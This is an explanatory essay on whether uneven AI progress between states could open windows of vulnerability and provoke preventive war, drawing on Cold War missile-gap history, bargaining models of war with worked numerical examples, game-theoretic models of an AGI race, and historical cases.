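# Uneven AI Progress Between States and the Risk of War: Windows of Vulnerability

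## What is a window of vulnerability, and how could AI open one?

A window of vulnerability is a limited period in which a state is easier to attack or coerce than it was before or will be later. For a state that could exploit it, the same period is a window of opportunity. Scholars of war have long thought such periods dangerous, because a government that expects to do worse by waiting has a reason to fight now. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in the idea. The United States and China lead in developing the technology, which has uses in intelligence work, weapons and cyber operations. It is advancing quickly enough that one state might pull ahead before the others can adjust. That state might then use force because it could win easily. A rival might use force to stop the gap from growing, or a smaller state that has bought the technology might use it against a neighbour.

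A country switches off the radars along one border for six weeks while engineers install better ones. During those weeks, its air force would spot incoming aircraft late or not at all. This period is the country's window of vulnerability and its neighbour's window of opportunity. Most neighbours would do nothing, but one that already expects a war has a reason to start it before the new radars come on. That would be a preventive attack, in which a state uses force now because it expects to be relatively weaker later. Now suppose the country with its radars off learns that crews across the border are loading bombs, and strikes their airfield first. This is a pre-emptive attack, in which a state uses force because it believes the other side is about to strike.

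Politicians often blur "preventive" and "pre-emptive". In 2002, for example, the American government spoke of "preemptive" measures against states it suspected of developing nuclear, biological or chemical arms. In the Royal Australian Air Force's glossary, a preventive strike stops an adversary from acquiring a capability to attack, while a pre-emptive strike responds to an obvious threat. The political scientist Jack Levy uses "preventive" more strictly, only for a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power, and would rather call prevention a motive for war than a type of war. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, argues that pre-emptive war is more likely when striking first brings a large advantage, and preventive war when windows are large. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, real advantages from moving first are very rare, but governments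 often imagine that they have one.

### The missile gap and the window that followed it

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Two months later it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and this supposed shortfall became known as the "missile gap".

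American intelligence agencies had few ways to check the size of the Soviet missile force. Foreigners could not travel in most of the USSR, the agencies had no well-placed agents in the missile programme for most of the decade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting of mass production. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a history by two former CIA analysts, reports that American estimates differed widely. In 1960 the US Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA's figure fell between.

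To show that the USSR had no missile sites beyond those already found, the analysts needed photographs of every plausible location, which satellites made possible. The first fully successful satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the USSR than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working secretly for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By that September the agencies had cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, now available from the State Department. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and held to about 50, partly because he thought Soviet foreign policy was so aggressive that a substantial force must lie behind it. A later estimate in the State Department's historical collection put deployment of the first Soviet ICBM at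 four launchers at one complex. Bird and Bird conclude that the missile gap favoured the United States by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

By the mid-1970s the argument had moved from the number of Soviet missiles to their accuracy. In 1974 the USSR began to deploy ICBMs that carried several warheads, each able to hit a separate target. American ICBMs sat in silos, underground shafts hardened against blast. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) recounts a common calculation that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of those missiles by firing as few as 210 of their own 1,400. The window was expected to open in the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles would become accurate enough, and to close in the middle or late 1980s, when new American missiles would arrive.

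The United States would still have had its submarines and bombers after a Soviet strike on its ICBMs, but critics argued that only the ICBMs could destroy Soviet silos. Without them, a president could retaliate only against cities, and the Soviets would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. The critics feared that the president might therefore do nothing, and that Soviet leaders, foreseeing this, might push harder everywhere else. Paul Nitze, a veteran official and a leading voice in the debate, worried most about this added Soviet pressure. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought a future crisis could run like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with the roles reversed. During the debate, a writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that no Soviet source supported this theory about Soviet thinking.

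The calculation depended on how close to a silo a warhead would land. A warhead had to land within about 1,000 feet (300 metres) of a silo to destroy it, according to *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024). In 1976 Team B, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the CIA's evidence and leaned towards the worst case, and official estimates then moved the same way. By about 1980, American intelligence estimated that half the warheads from the newest Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets.

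The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), under the retired general Brent Scowcroft, accepted that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos. But it argued, in a passage reprinted by the American defence think tank NIPP (2024), that the silos should not be considered alone, because bombers and ICBMs protected each other. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive well before missiles from the Soviet interior. If the Soviets timed both to land together, the warning would let most of the alert bombers escape. If they fired both at once, the bomber bases would be hit first, and the United States could launch its ICBMs after nuclear explosions on its own soil but before the Soviet ICBMs arrived. The commission still worried that if only one side could destroy the other's hardened targets, its leaders might feel tempted in a crisis.

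After the Cold War, Podvig examined the Soviet side using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet defence official, which include results of missile flight tests. Soviet missiles were accurate to 350 to 400 metres in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Missiles accurate to 220 metres entered service only in 1988, and the Soviet force did not reach the silo-killing capability that American intelligence had ascribed to it a decade earlier until 1991, and then only barely. Podvig concludes that the window did not exist. His case on capability is hard to dispute because it rests on the Soviets' own measurements, but he has to infer more about intention, from spending on hardened silos and mobile launchers and from a project for guided warheads that the Soviets never deployed.

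The alarm still helped win support for new American missiles, which were accurate enough to open a real window of vulnerability for Soviet silos from 1986, as von Hippel points out. The Soviet Union responded by putting many of its ICBMs on trucks and trains.

### How AI could open a window

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that a window opens when AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt, whether by hiding their forces better or by adopting the same tools. The window stays open until those states catch up. The cause might be a sudden leap in AI or a slow bureaucracy on the threatened side.

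Some of these windows would be hard to see. If a state uses AI to find more in the satellite pictures it already collects, its rivals have nothing new to photograph. Covering the seabed with sensors or building a vast missile defence, by contrast, takes physical construction, which gives rivals time to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues more broadly that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. Even with missiles, which need launch sites and rail spurs, the false belief in a "missile gap" lasted four years.

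If secrecy keeps a state from knowing that it has fallen behind, it has no reason to strike preventively, although the leader may have an opportunity to exploit its lead. Secrecy can also cause a state to believe wrongly that it has fallen behind, which gives it a motive to strike even though no gap exists. Karl Mueller emphasises this danger in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that even if no AI could ever disarm a nuclear power, the fear that a rival will soon be able to do so could prompt an attack.

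Two other contributors disagree about whether faster progress would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the worst risk is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the hazard because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. On Winter-Levy's account of the two speeds, a faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty but also leave less time to adapt.

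### What it means to be "ahead in AI"

In 1961 the USSR had at most a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States, and 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Whether it was ahead depended on which missiles one counted. "Ahead in AI" is even less precise, and can mean at least four things.

A state may lead a rival in AI because its companies or laboratories build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. It may have more compute, the computing power needed to train AI systems and run them, which limits how many copies can work at once. Its military may adopt AI faster, using it in planning, targeting and logistics while the rival's is still running trials. Or it may have better access to models built elsewhere, through purchase, alliance, free download or theft.

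Different countries can hold these leads. The best model gives little military advantage while it stays in a company's data centre, and armed forces seldom adopt a technology as fast as it changes. They have to test it, rewrite doctrine and retrain people, as Winter-Levy told Rodriguez. A state with a second-rate model in every headquarters could well be more dangerous to its neighbours than a state whose forces don't yet use its better one. A lead in compute depends partly on where chips are made, and a large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. A lead in access is the quickest to gain and perhaps the easiest to lose, because a supplier can cut it off. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, count five separate AI "races" between the United States and China alone.

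### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

The most alarming claims concern AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most of them. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved much earlier. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few researchers believe it has already arrived.

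The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems take over improving AI, with better systems building still better ones. This loop is known as an intelligence explosion. Whether it will happen is disputed, but Rendall and colleagues think AI's current role in writing AI software is arguably an early stage of it. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in ten years is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, a state one year behind the leader would be behind by about ten years of technological progress at the normal pace, provided the leader's armed forces could absorb the new inventions quickly enough. A lag that hardly matters today could therefore open a wide window of vulnerability even if it stayed the same length.

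The most extreme case is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Unlike with Cold War windows, the losing side could not count on the window closing again. A government that believed a rival was about to gain such a lead might think this was its last chance to act. There are serious doubts that any lead could go so far, especially against states with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy also points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite overwhelming technical superiority.

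### Four ways a gap could lead to an attack

Talk of an AI gap "causing war" runs together several situations with different attackers.

| Case | Attacker | Target | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader exploits its edge | The state ahead in AI | A weaker rival, or something the rival holds | Gain, while victory or coercion is cheap |
| Laggard strikes before the gap grows | A state falling behind | The leader's AI programme, or the leader itself | Fear of being much weaker later |
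| Leader strikes to keep its monopoly | The state ahead in AI | The AI programme of a state that is catching up | Fear of losing the lead |
| Third state uses a temporary edge | A state outside the front rank, with good access or fast adoption | A weaker neighbour | Gain, before the neighbour obtains the same tools |

A leading state that goes to war to exploit its advantage needs that advantage to be real, or the war will go badly. If it expects others to catch up, it may also have a preventive reason to attack soon. The United States had such an opening in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. According to Winter-Levy, its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate a first strike and did not want to be the aggressor in a new war.

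A state that is behind in AI could attack because it believes its rival's progress threatens it, even if that belief is wrong. Its likely targets are data centres, chips and the people who work with them, and it might use sabotage or a cyberattack as easily as missiles. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they say either might take the risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way on the other side.

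A leading state that strikes to keep its monopoly also acts from fear, but it is the stronger side and usually attacks a programme at an early stage. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the familiar nuclear parallel.

Windows between states other than the United States and China get the least attention, because most writing on the subject is about those two. The attacker would not have to build any AI. It might buy targeting software and drones from a leading power, or use a freely available model for military purposes a year before its neighbour does. Its window closes when the neighbour gets the same technology or the supplier withdraws its support. If neither state has nuclear weapons, the threat of nuclear retaliation that restrains the great powers may be absent.

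## Why would a shift in power lead to war at all?

War destroys lives, money and often what the two sides are fighting over. If two governments can roughly foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the damage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

In a simple bargaining example, two players must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, the expected winnings of $50 minus the $20 cost. Any split that gives each player more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than a fight. The more a fight costs, the wider the range of such splits.

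A wide gap in strength does not cause war in this example. If one player had an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to that player and nothing to the other, so they could settle on any split that gave the stronger player between $60 and $100. Similarly, a state with a large and lasting lead in AI might get much of what it wants by threats alone. The weaker state would suffer, but neither state would have a reason to fight.

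Fearon also finds the usual explanation of preventive war incomplete. It holds that a declining state attacks because it expects a stronger rival to attack it later, but it doesn't explain why the two states fail to make a deal instead. The rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it has strong reason to offer concessions, now and in the future, that would make an attack pointless.

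### Private information and broken promises

One obstacle to a deal is private information. If both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and some strengths disappear once the other side learns of them. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan had good reason to think its army would do better than the Russians expected, but explaining why would have given away its plans. A state with an AI-built cyber weapon would have the same problem, because a convincing demonstration would show the rival what to repair.

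Fearon doubts that this happens often. If hidden military strength mattered a great deal, leaders would lower their estimate of their chance of winning whenever an opponent refused to back down. He knows of no clear case in which they did.

The other obstacle is a commitment problem. A rising state cannot guarantee that it won't use its future strength, because no court or police force can make it keep its word, so a bargain made today may not hold. This can lead to war even if both governments agree about who is stronger and understand each other's intentions perfectly. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear invasion. A government might be confident that a rival with superintelligence would never attack it, and still expect to give way in every later dispute over trade, territory or allies.

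States may also fight over a prize that seems impossible to divide, such as a decisive strategic advantage, which only one state can hold. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, or even draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible prizes are really another commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some agreement to a costly fight, but neither can rely on the other to abide by it.

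Powell thinks private information explains why some wars start better than it explains why wars last. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows what the other can do. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 went on for at least ten years. His alternative explanation is large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is temporarily strong can secure a good outcome by fighting now, so its rising rival must offer at least as much to prevent war. The rival can hand over everything in dispute today, but it can credibly promise only future concessions that it won't be able to take back by force. If the present and future concessions together are worth less to the declining state than war, it fights.

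According to Powell, first-strike advantages work in the same way. Suppose that whoever strikes first in the $100 game wins 80 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $60 to either player, and $100 cannot be divided so that both get $60. A player who keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike first, and that is itself a sudden shift in power.

A similar problem arises when states dispute something that is itself a source of strength. Fearon found in later work that states can trade such things peacefully if each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. The danger arises when a single transfer, such as that of a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. Transferring control of advanced chip factories might have a similar effect.

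### A worked example

A small model, simplified from Fearon's and Powell's, shows how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. A rising state, A, and a declining state, B, dispute an income of 1 per period, such as the revenue from a shipping lane. They can divide the income peacefully or fight one war, after which the winner would keep all of it permanently. A would win with probability p today and p′ from the next period on. War would cost A a total of cA and B a total of cB. Both states value the future slightly less than the present, so 1 received next period is worth d today, where d is slightly less than 1. All income from today onward is then worth 1/(1 − d).

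1. If B fights today, it expects (1 − p)/(1 − d) − cB.
2. If B waits, A could fight next period and expect p′/(1 − d) − cA. A will accept nothing less than that.
3. B can therefore hope for at most the remainder from then on, which is (1 − p′)/(1 − d) + cA.
4. Suppose A gives B everything today, which is the most it can do. Peace is then worth at most 1 + d[(1 − p′)/(1 − d) + cA] to B.

B fights if war is worth more to it than this best possible peace. Multiplying both amounts by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition for war:

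d·p′ − p > (1 − d)(cB + d·cA)

The left side is how much A's odds improve, discounted slightly because the improvement comes later. The right side is what the two states save by not fighting.

Suppose d is 0.9, so that the income for all time is worth 10, and suppose the two states are evenly matched today and war costs each of them 1. War today is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to B. If A's odds of winning are about to jump to 0.9, A could expect 9 − 1 = 8 from a war next period, which leaves B with 2, worth 1.8 today. Adding today's income of 1, B gets 2.8 from peace, which is less than 4, so it fights. If A's odds will rise only to 0.55, the same calculation makes peace worth 5.95 to B, and it does not fight.

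| A's odds now | A's odds next period | Cost of war to each side | d·p′ − p | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.19 | B attacks |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | −0.005 | 0.19 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.31 | 1.9 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.019 | B attacks |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.19 | B attacks, although it is the stronger side |

The speed of a shift matters as much as its size. With costs of 1 for each side, a single jump from 0.5 has to take A's odds above about 0.77 to cause a war. If A's odds instead climbed from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight steps of 0.05, no step would come near the size of that jump. B would end up just as weak as after a sudden jump to 0.9, but fighting would never be better for B than waiting.

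With costs of 10 each, no shift in power is large enough to lead to war, because even if B were certain to win, the war would cost as much as the prize is worth. Nuclear retaliation is the obvious source of costs that high. At the other extreme, an attack that costs almost nothing can be worthwhile even when the shift is small, as in the fourth row. Sabotaging a data centre might cost that little, but unlike war in the model, it would hardly settle a dispute for good.

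In the last row, B has an 80 per cent chance of winning today and attacks because its lead is about to shrink. A "declining" state can therefore be a laggard that expects to fall further behind, a leader about to lose its monopoly on a technology, or a third state with a temporary edge over a neighbour. The model gives least support to the fear that a leader will attack purely for gain, because a leader that expects to keep its edge can use threats to win concessions without fighting a war.

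### How much the numbers can bear

The 0.19 threshold depends on who sets the terms once A is strong. It assumes that A then takes only as much as it could get by fighting. In Fearon's model, A makes all the offers, so it leaves B with the least B would accept. The threshold then falls to cB(1 − d)², or 0.01 in the example, and a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough for war.

Patience has a large effect too. If d is 0.99, the prize is worth 100, so losing 1 to war matters little by comparison. The threshold drops to about 0.02, and even the small step to 0.55 leads to war. Powell avoids this by assuming that war destroys a fixed share of the prize. Very patient states then go to war only if A's odds rise by more than the share destroyed divided by the share left. The rise has to exceed 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the prize, and no rise is large enough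 if war destroys half. A forecast about AI and war therefore needs to estimate how destructive the war would be as well as how fast AI will advance.

A rising state may also gain by limiting its own strength. In the first row of the table, B attacks and A gets 4 from the war. If A could limit its future odds to 0.75, B would prefer peace and A would get at least 5.85. Fearon sees something similar in the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory let others gain some too. But A would have to show B that it had limited its strength and convince B that the limit would last.

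Powell also describes a case in which both countries would gain from a settlement but the faction in power fights anyway, because victory would help it stay in office. In another of his cases, a state fights because it is unwilling to keep paying for its defence indefinitely. A state behind in AI might reason the same way if it had to buy more and more chips just to keep up. Fearon doubts that the commitment problem often causes war by itself. He thinks it more often makes a government more willing to take risks, as fear of Russia's growth did for German leaders in 1914.

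### Gradual, abrupt and "spiky" gains

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, applies similar reasoning to AI without a formal model. It describes two nations, a leader that can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and a second nation that is permanently behind and can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait.

If AI improves gradually as countries put more resources into it, the laggard has little reason to attack, because it loses less by waiting than it would in a conflict. If AI improves abruptly, so that a small lead soon becomes a decisive one, the laggard may expect to lose more by waiting than by attacking. In the worked example, the step to 0.55 is the gradual case and the jump to 0.9 is the abrupt one.

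Pruet and colleagues place "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, between the two. They give cyber security as an example of an area where models have improved rapidly. A spike matters to the bargaining model if it changes the odds in a war that the two states might actually fight. A sudden lead in breaking into networks could do so if the other side's air defences depend on those networks, but might hardly matter if they don't. A spike could also reduce the resources an attack requires, which lowers the threshold for war even if the odds of victory barely change.

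So far, the strongest models have tended to get better at mathematics, coding and writing together. Pruet and colleagues point out that if this continues, whoever reaches one threshold first will probably reach many others first. A state could then gain in several military fields at once, and the combined jump might be large even if each gain were modest.

Steady growth in computing power can also produce sudden military effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a plan for moving supplies that looks sound for seven moves and fails on the eighth. A planner that looks only seven moves ahead will fall into this trap, while one that looks eight ahead will avoid it and can set similar traps for others. Planning slightly further ahead would thus make a new set of operations possible all at once.

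Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, which can smooth out an abrupt gain in AI capability. If a breakthrough takes five years to reach units in the field, the odds of victory may change gradually even though the AI model improved suddenly. The bargaining model concerns the odds of victory, so a sharp rise on a laboratory test is weak evidence that war has become more likely. The exception would be a capability that armed forces can adopt quickly, such as a cyber tool that a small team can use at once.

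### Shifts that a rival cannot see

In the simplest models, both states know that power will shift, and the shift has causes that neither chooses, such as faster economic growth. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments do choose. If a rival can observe the investment, its threat to attack deters the investment, and neither side fights. If the investment can be hidden, a government may be tempted to build the new capability in secret and reveal it once it is ready. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence, and some of those attacks would hit states that were not building anything. AI progress can be hard to see from outside, so the argument suggests that states might attack on suspicion.

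Even with full transparency, the threat of attack keeps the peace only if the threatened state is willing to give up the investment. A government can abandon a weapons programme without much harm to its economy, but AI brings commercial and scientific benefits even if no army uses it. Pruet and colleagues therefore expect the leading state to try to stay ahead whether progress is gradual or abrupt. A threat that would stop a weapons programme might fail to stop an AI programme, so transparency may do less for peace here than it does in Debs and Monteiro's model.

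Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, another study of commitment problems, drops the assumption that states know how power will shift. States in its model must estimate the shift from past and present strength, and they revise their estimates over time. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than standard models predict.

Doubt about how far a rival will rise can favour peace. In the worked example, suppose B does not know whether A's odds will jump to 0.9 or rise only to 0.55. With war costs of 1 each, B attacks only if it thinks the chance of the jump is above about 62 per cent. A government that has heard many failed predictions about AI may never be that sure. Doubt about what the rival has already built, however, can favour an attack.

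The bargaining model also has trouble predicting which states will fight. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues this about explanations that rest on uncertainty. If some condition reliably identified which pairs of states would fight, those states could see it too, and would change their bargaining until the motive for war disappeared or the uncertainty returned. Any condition used to explain war must therefore also exist between states that remain at peace. Analysts can use the model to judge which situations look more dangerous, but not to predict that a particular one will end in war.

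### Models of the AI race

Several recent papers model the race to AGI directly. Many start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the players are the United States and China. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in a single round each chooses to sabotage the other.

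Root then adds "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition usually makes cooperation easier by letting players punish cheating. An analogy in Fearon's article may explain it. He compares states that face a large first-strike advantage to two gunslingers, each of whom could shoot the other in the back. A player who may not survive the first betrayal can't count on punishing it in a later round.

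In the last of Root's games, both countries also face dangers that build up over time. Criminals might misuse AGI, it might spread to other states, or it might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. These shared dangers could give both countries a reason to cooperate on limiting AGI's spread. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a similar result in another RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. If the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first, mutual restraint becomes stable, because neither side gains by breaking it alone.

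*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first released in December 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about shared danger. In its model, two identical rivals are developing AGI, and each must decide when to deploy it. The first to deploy incurs a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the winner gains a prize V while the loser gets almost nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and both sides lose D, whoever caused it. More time on safety research raises π.

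Tan compares going first with coming second. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same either way, so each rival prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if πV exceeds I plus that expected loss. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where a rational player deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

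Suppose π is 0.5, I is 1, V is 10 and D is 20. Going first is worth 5 − 10 − 1 = −6 and coming second is worth −10, so each rival rushes to go first. With these values of π, I and D, the region runs from a prize of 2 to a prize of 22. If the catastrophe becomes twice as bad, the top of the region rises to 42 while the bottom stays at 2. The race is then as fast as before, but more irrational for the two players taken together. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back survives. There, a worse catastrophe does make a first strike harder to justify.

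The result depends on leaving out the outcome in which neither rival deploys. Each would then get 0, which is better than either −6 or −10. Tan excludes this outcome by assuming that the race is already under way and that the other side will deploy if given the chance. Abraham and colleagues study the choice before the race begins, when restraint is still possible. They therefore disagree mainly about a political question, whether either government could still come to believe that the other would stop.

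Tan also assumes at first that both sides are equally careful. If one state thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's, the shared danger no longer cancels out and instead gives it a reason to go faster. If catastrophe again means a loss of 20, a state that puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4 gains an extra 2 from going first. This gain grows with the size of the loss, so a state that fears catastrophe more races harder.

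The players in Tan's model can only deploy or wait, so the suicide region gives them a reason to hurry but not to go to war. That hurry could still lead to war, though. In the example above, a rival could lose 6 by going first or 10 by coming second. An attack that reliably stopped the other side's programme would look better than either if the attacker lost less than 6. Root does allow sabotage and strikes. But the conclusions in all these papers depend on payoffs that their authors chose, and no one has measured the value of AGI, the chance that it would be safe or the losses from a strike that delayed it.

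One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the loser were sure of getting half, neither side would have a reason to attack first. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could take back the loser's half at any time, and the loser would know this before the race ended.

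## Have states that were falling behind attacked in the past?

A model can show that a declining state has a reason to attack, but not how often governments act on such reasons. Richard Ned Lebow looked to history to answer that question in *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984). Van Evera points out in *Causes of War* that until the 1980s, historians called many wars "preventive", but scholars had not proposed the underlying shifts in power as a distinct cause of war.

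Van Evera counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably arose from a window, real or imagined, and he found preventive motives in most of the wars he surveyed. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In *Preventive War*, which builds on his 1987 article, Levy agrees that preventive reasoning appears in many decisions for war, but he can think of no war that it caused on its own. The two positions are compatible, because fear of decline may contribute to many wars but lead to one only when there is also a quarrel and a fair chance of victory.

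Dale Copeland (2000) built a general theory of major war around decline. In Levy's summary, a shift in power is more dangerous when two states are much stronger than the rest. The declining state is then unlikely to find allies strong enough to restore the balance, and it worries less that a third power will benefit if the war weakens both sides. A contest between the United States and China would fit that description fairly well.

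Levy adds that decline is more likely to lead to an attack if it looks large, fast and permanent, if the rising state seems hostile, and if the declining state cannot rearm in time. In the mid-1930s Britain expected Germany's gains to be temporary, which Levy considers the critical reason for Britain's appeasement. At the end of the nineteenth century Britain let the United States overtake it without a war.

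### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

In the summer of 1914 Germany's leaders expected Russia to be much stronger by 1917, when it would finish enlarging its army and modernising its railways. According to Levy, German generals were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but they feared that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, argued in July that Germany would never again have such a good opportunity. Early in 1918 Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, who had been chancellor when the war began, said, "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war."

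In July 1914, however, Bethmann-Hollweg did not want a war with Russia and its allies. According to Van Evera, Bethmann-Hollweg thought the window was too small to justify starting one, but large enough to justify risking one so that Austria could crush Serbia. He reasoned that if Russia did fight, it was better for Germany to fight then than two years later.

The window also affected Russia, the rising side. Russian leaders knew that Germany was considering a preventive war, so they began to mobilise early in the crisis. News of these preparations alarmed the German generals, and Bethmann-Hollweg then dropped his belated attempt to restrain Austria. A fear about 1917 had led to a race to mobilise within days. Other scholars interpret these events differently. Stephen Peter Rosen, whom Van Evera cites, blames the war on ambition. Germany had also passed up an earlier chance for war in 1905,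 when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution.

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the closest precedent for a state that is falling behind attacking a leader whose advantage is growing. Levy calls it an exception, because weaker states rarely do this. Japan had begun a secret naval build-up in 1937, and the United States responded in earnest only after the fall of France in 1940. Japan would have the stronger fleet in the Pacific for a year or two, until new American ships reversed the balance. The war in Europe had also left British, French and Dutch colonies in Asia almost undefended. In July 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japanese planners expected their stocks to last two years at most, after which the navy could not sail.

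A settlement might have restored Japan's oil supply, but General Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister that October, feared the United States would use the time to grow stronger and then attack anyway. His fear was an example of the commitment problem. Japan's leaders also rushed the decision, which made matters worse. In late October the army's chief of staff refused to spend four or five days on further study, and Van Evera believes the top policy group never seriously discussed whether Japan could win. Copeland traces the conflict further back, to the trade barriers of the Depression, which threatened to cut Japan off from raw materials.

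An arms purchase can also open a window in which a rival has reason to attack. In 1955 Egypt agreed to buy a large quantity of Czech arms, and Israel attacked the next year, partly to act before Egypt became much stronger. Israel also had reason to hurry because Britain and France were willing to fight beside it and might not be again. A state whose neighbour ordered advanced military AI from a great power would be in a similar position.

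### American restraint towards the Soviet and Chinese bombs

The United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union. Besides the political qualms that Winter-Levy describes, Levy draws more general reasons from the American strategist Bernard Brodie. Brodie thought that the public would support bold action only out of great anger or fright, and that a rival's growing capability was not frightening enough. He also thought that politicians seldom gamble everything now for a speculative gain much later. A leader who starts a war has to answer for it, while the consequences of waiting may fall on a successor.

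Brodie's argument does not hold for every leader. Levy points to psychological research suggesting that people take greater risks to avoid a loss, and decline tends to feel like a loss. Some influential Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union during the 1950s. In 1953 a presidential study group warned that the United States' position was worsening over time and recommended a more aggressive policy, while admitting that this policy carried "a substantial risk of general war".

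A decade later, President John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China from getting the bomb. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, reports that the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. American officials decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Neither the Soviet Union nor China has ever used a nuclear weapon against anyone, though nobody at the time could have been sure they wouldn't.

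Fuhrmann describes several other attacks that governments considered and did not carry out.

| Period | Who considered an attack | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona nuclear plant | Egypt had plans but did not carry them out |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | Chinese nuclear facilities | No strike, although the two were clashing on their border |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | A South African nuclear plant | Moscow asked Washington for help and did not get it |
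| 1980s | India | Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant | Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved plans, but India called off the raid at the last minute |
| 1994 | United States | North Korean nuclear facilities | The two governments reached a deal, which later broke down |
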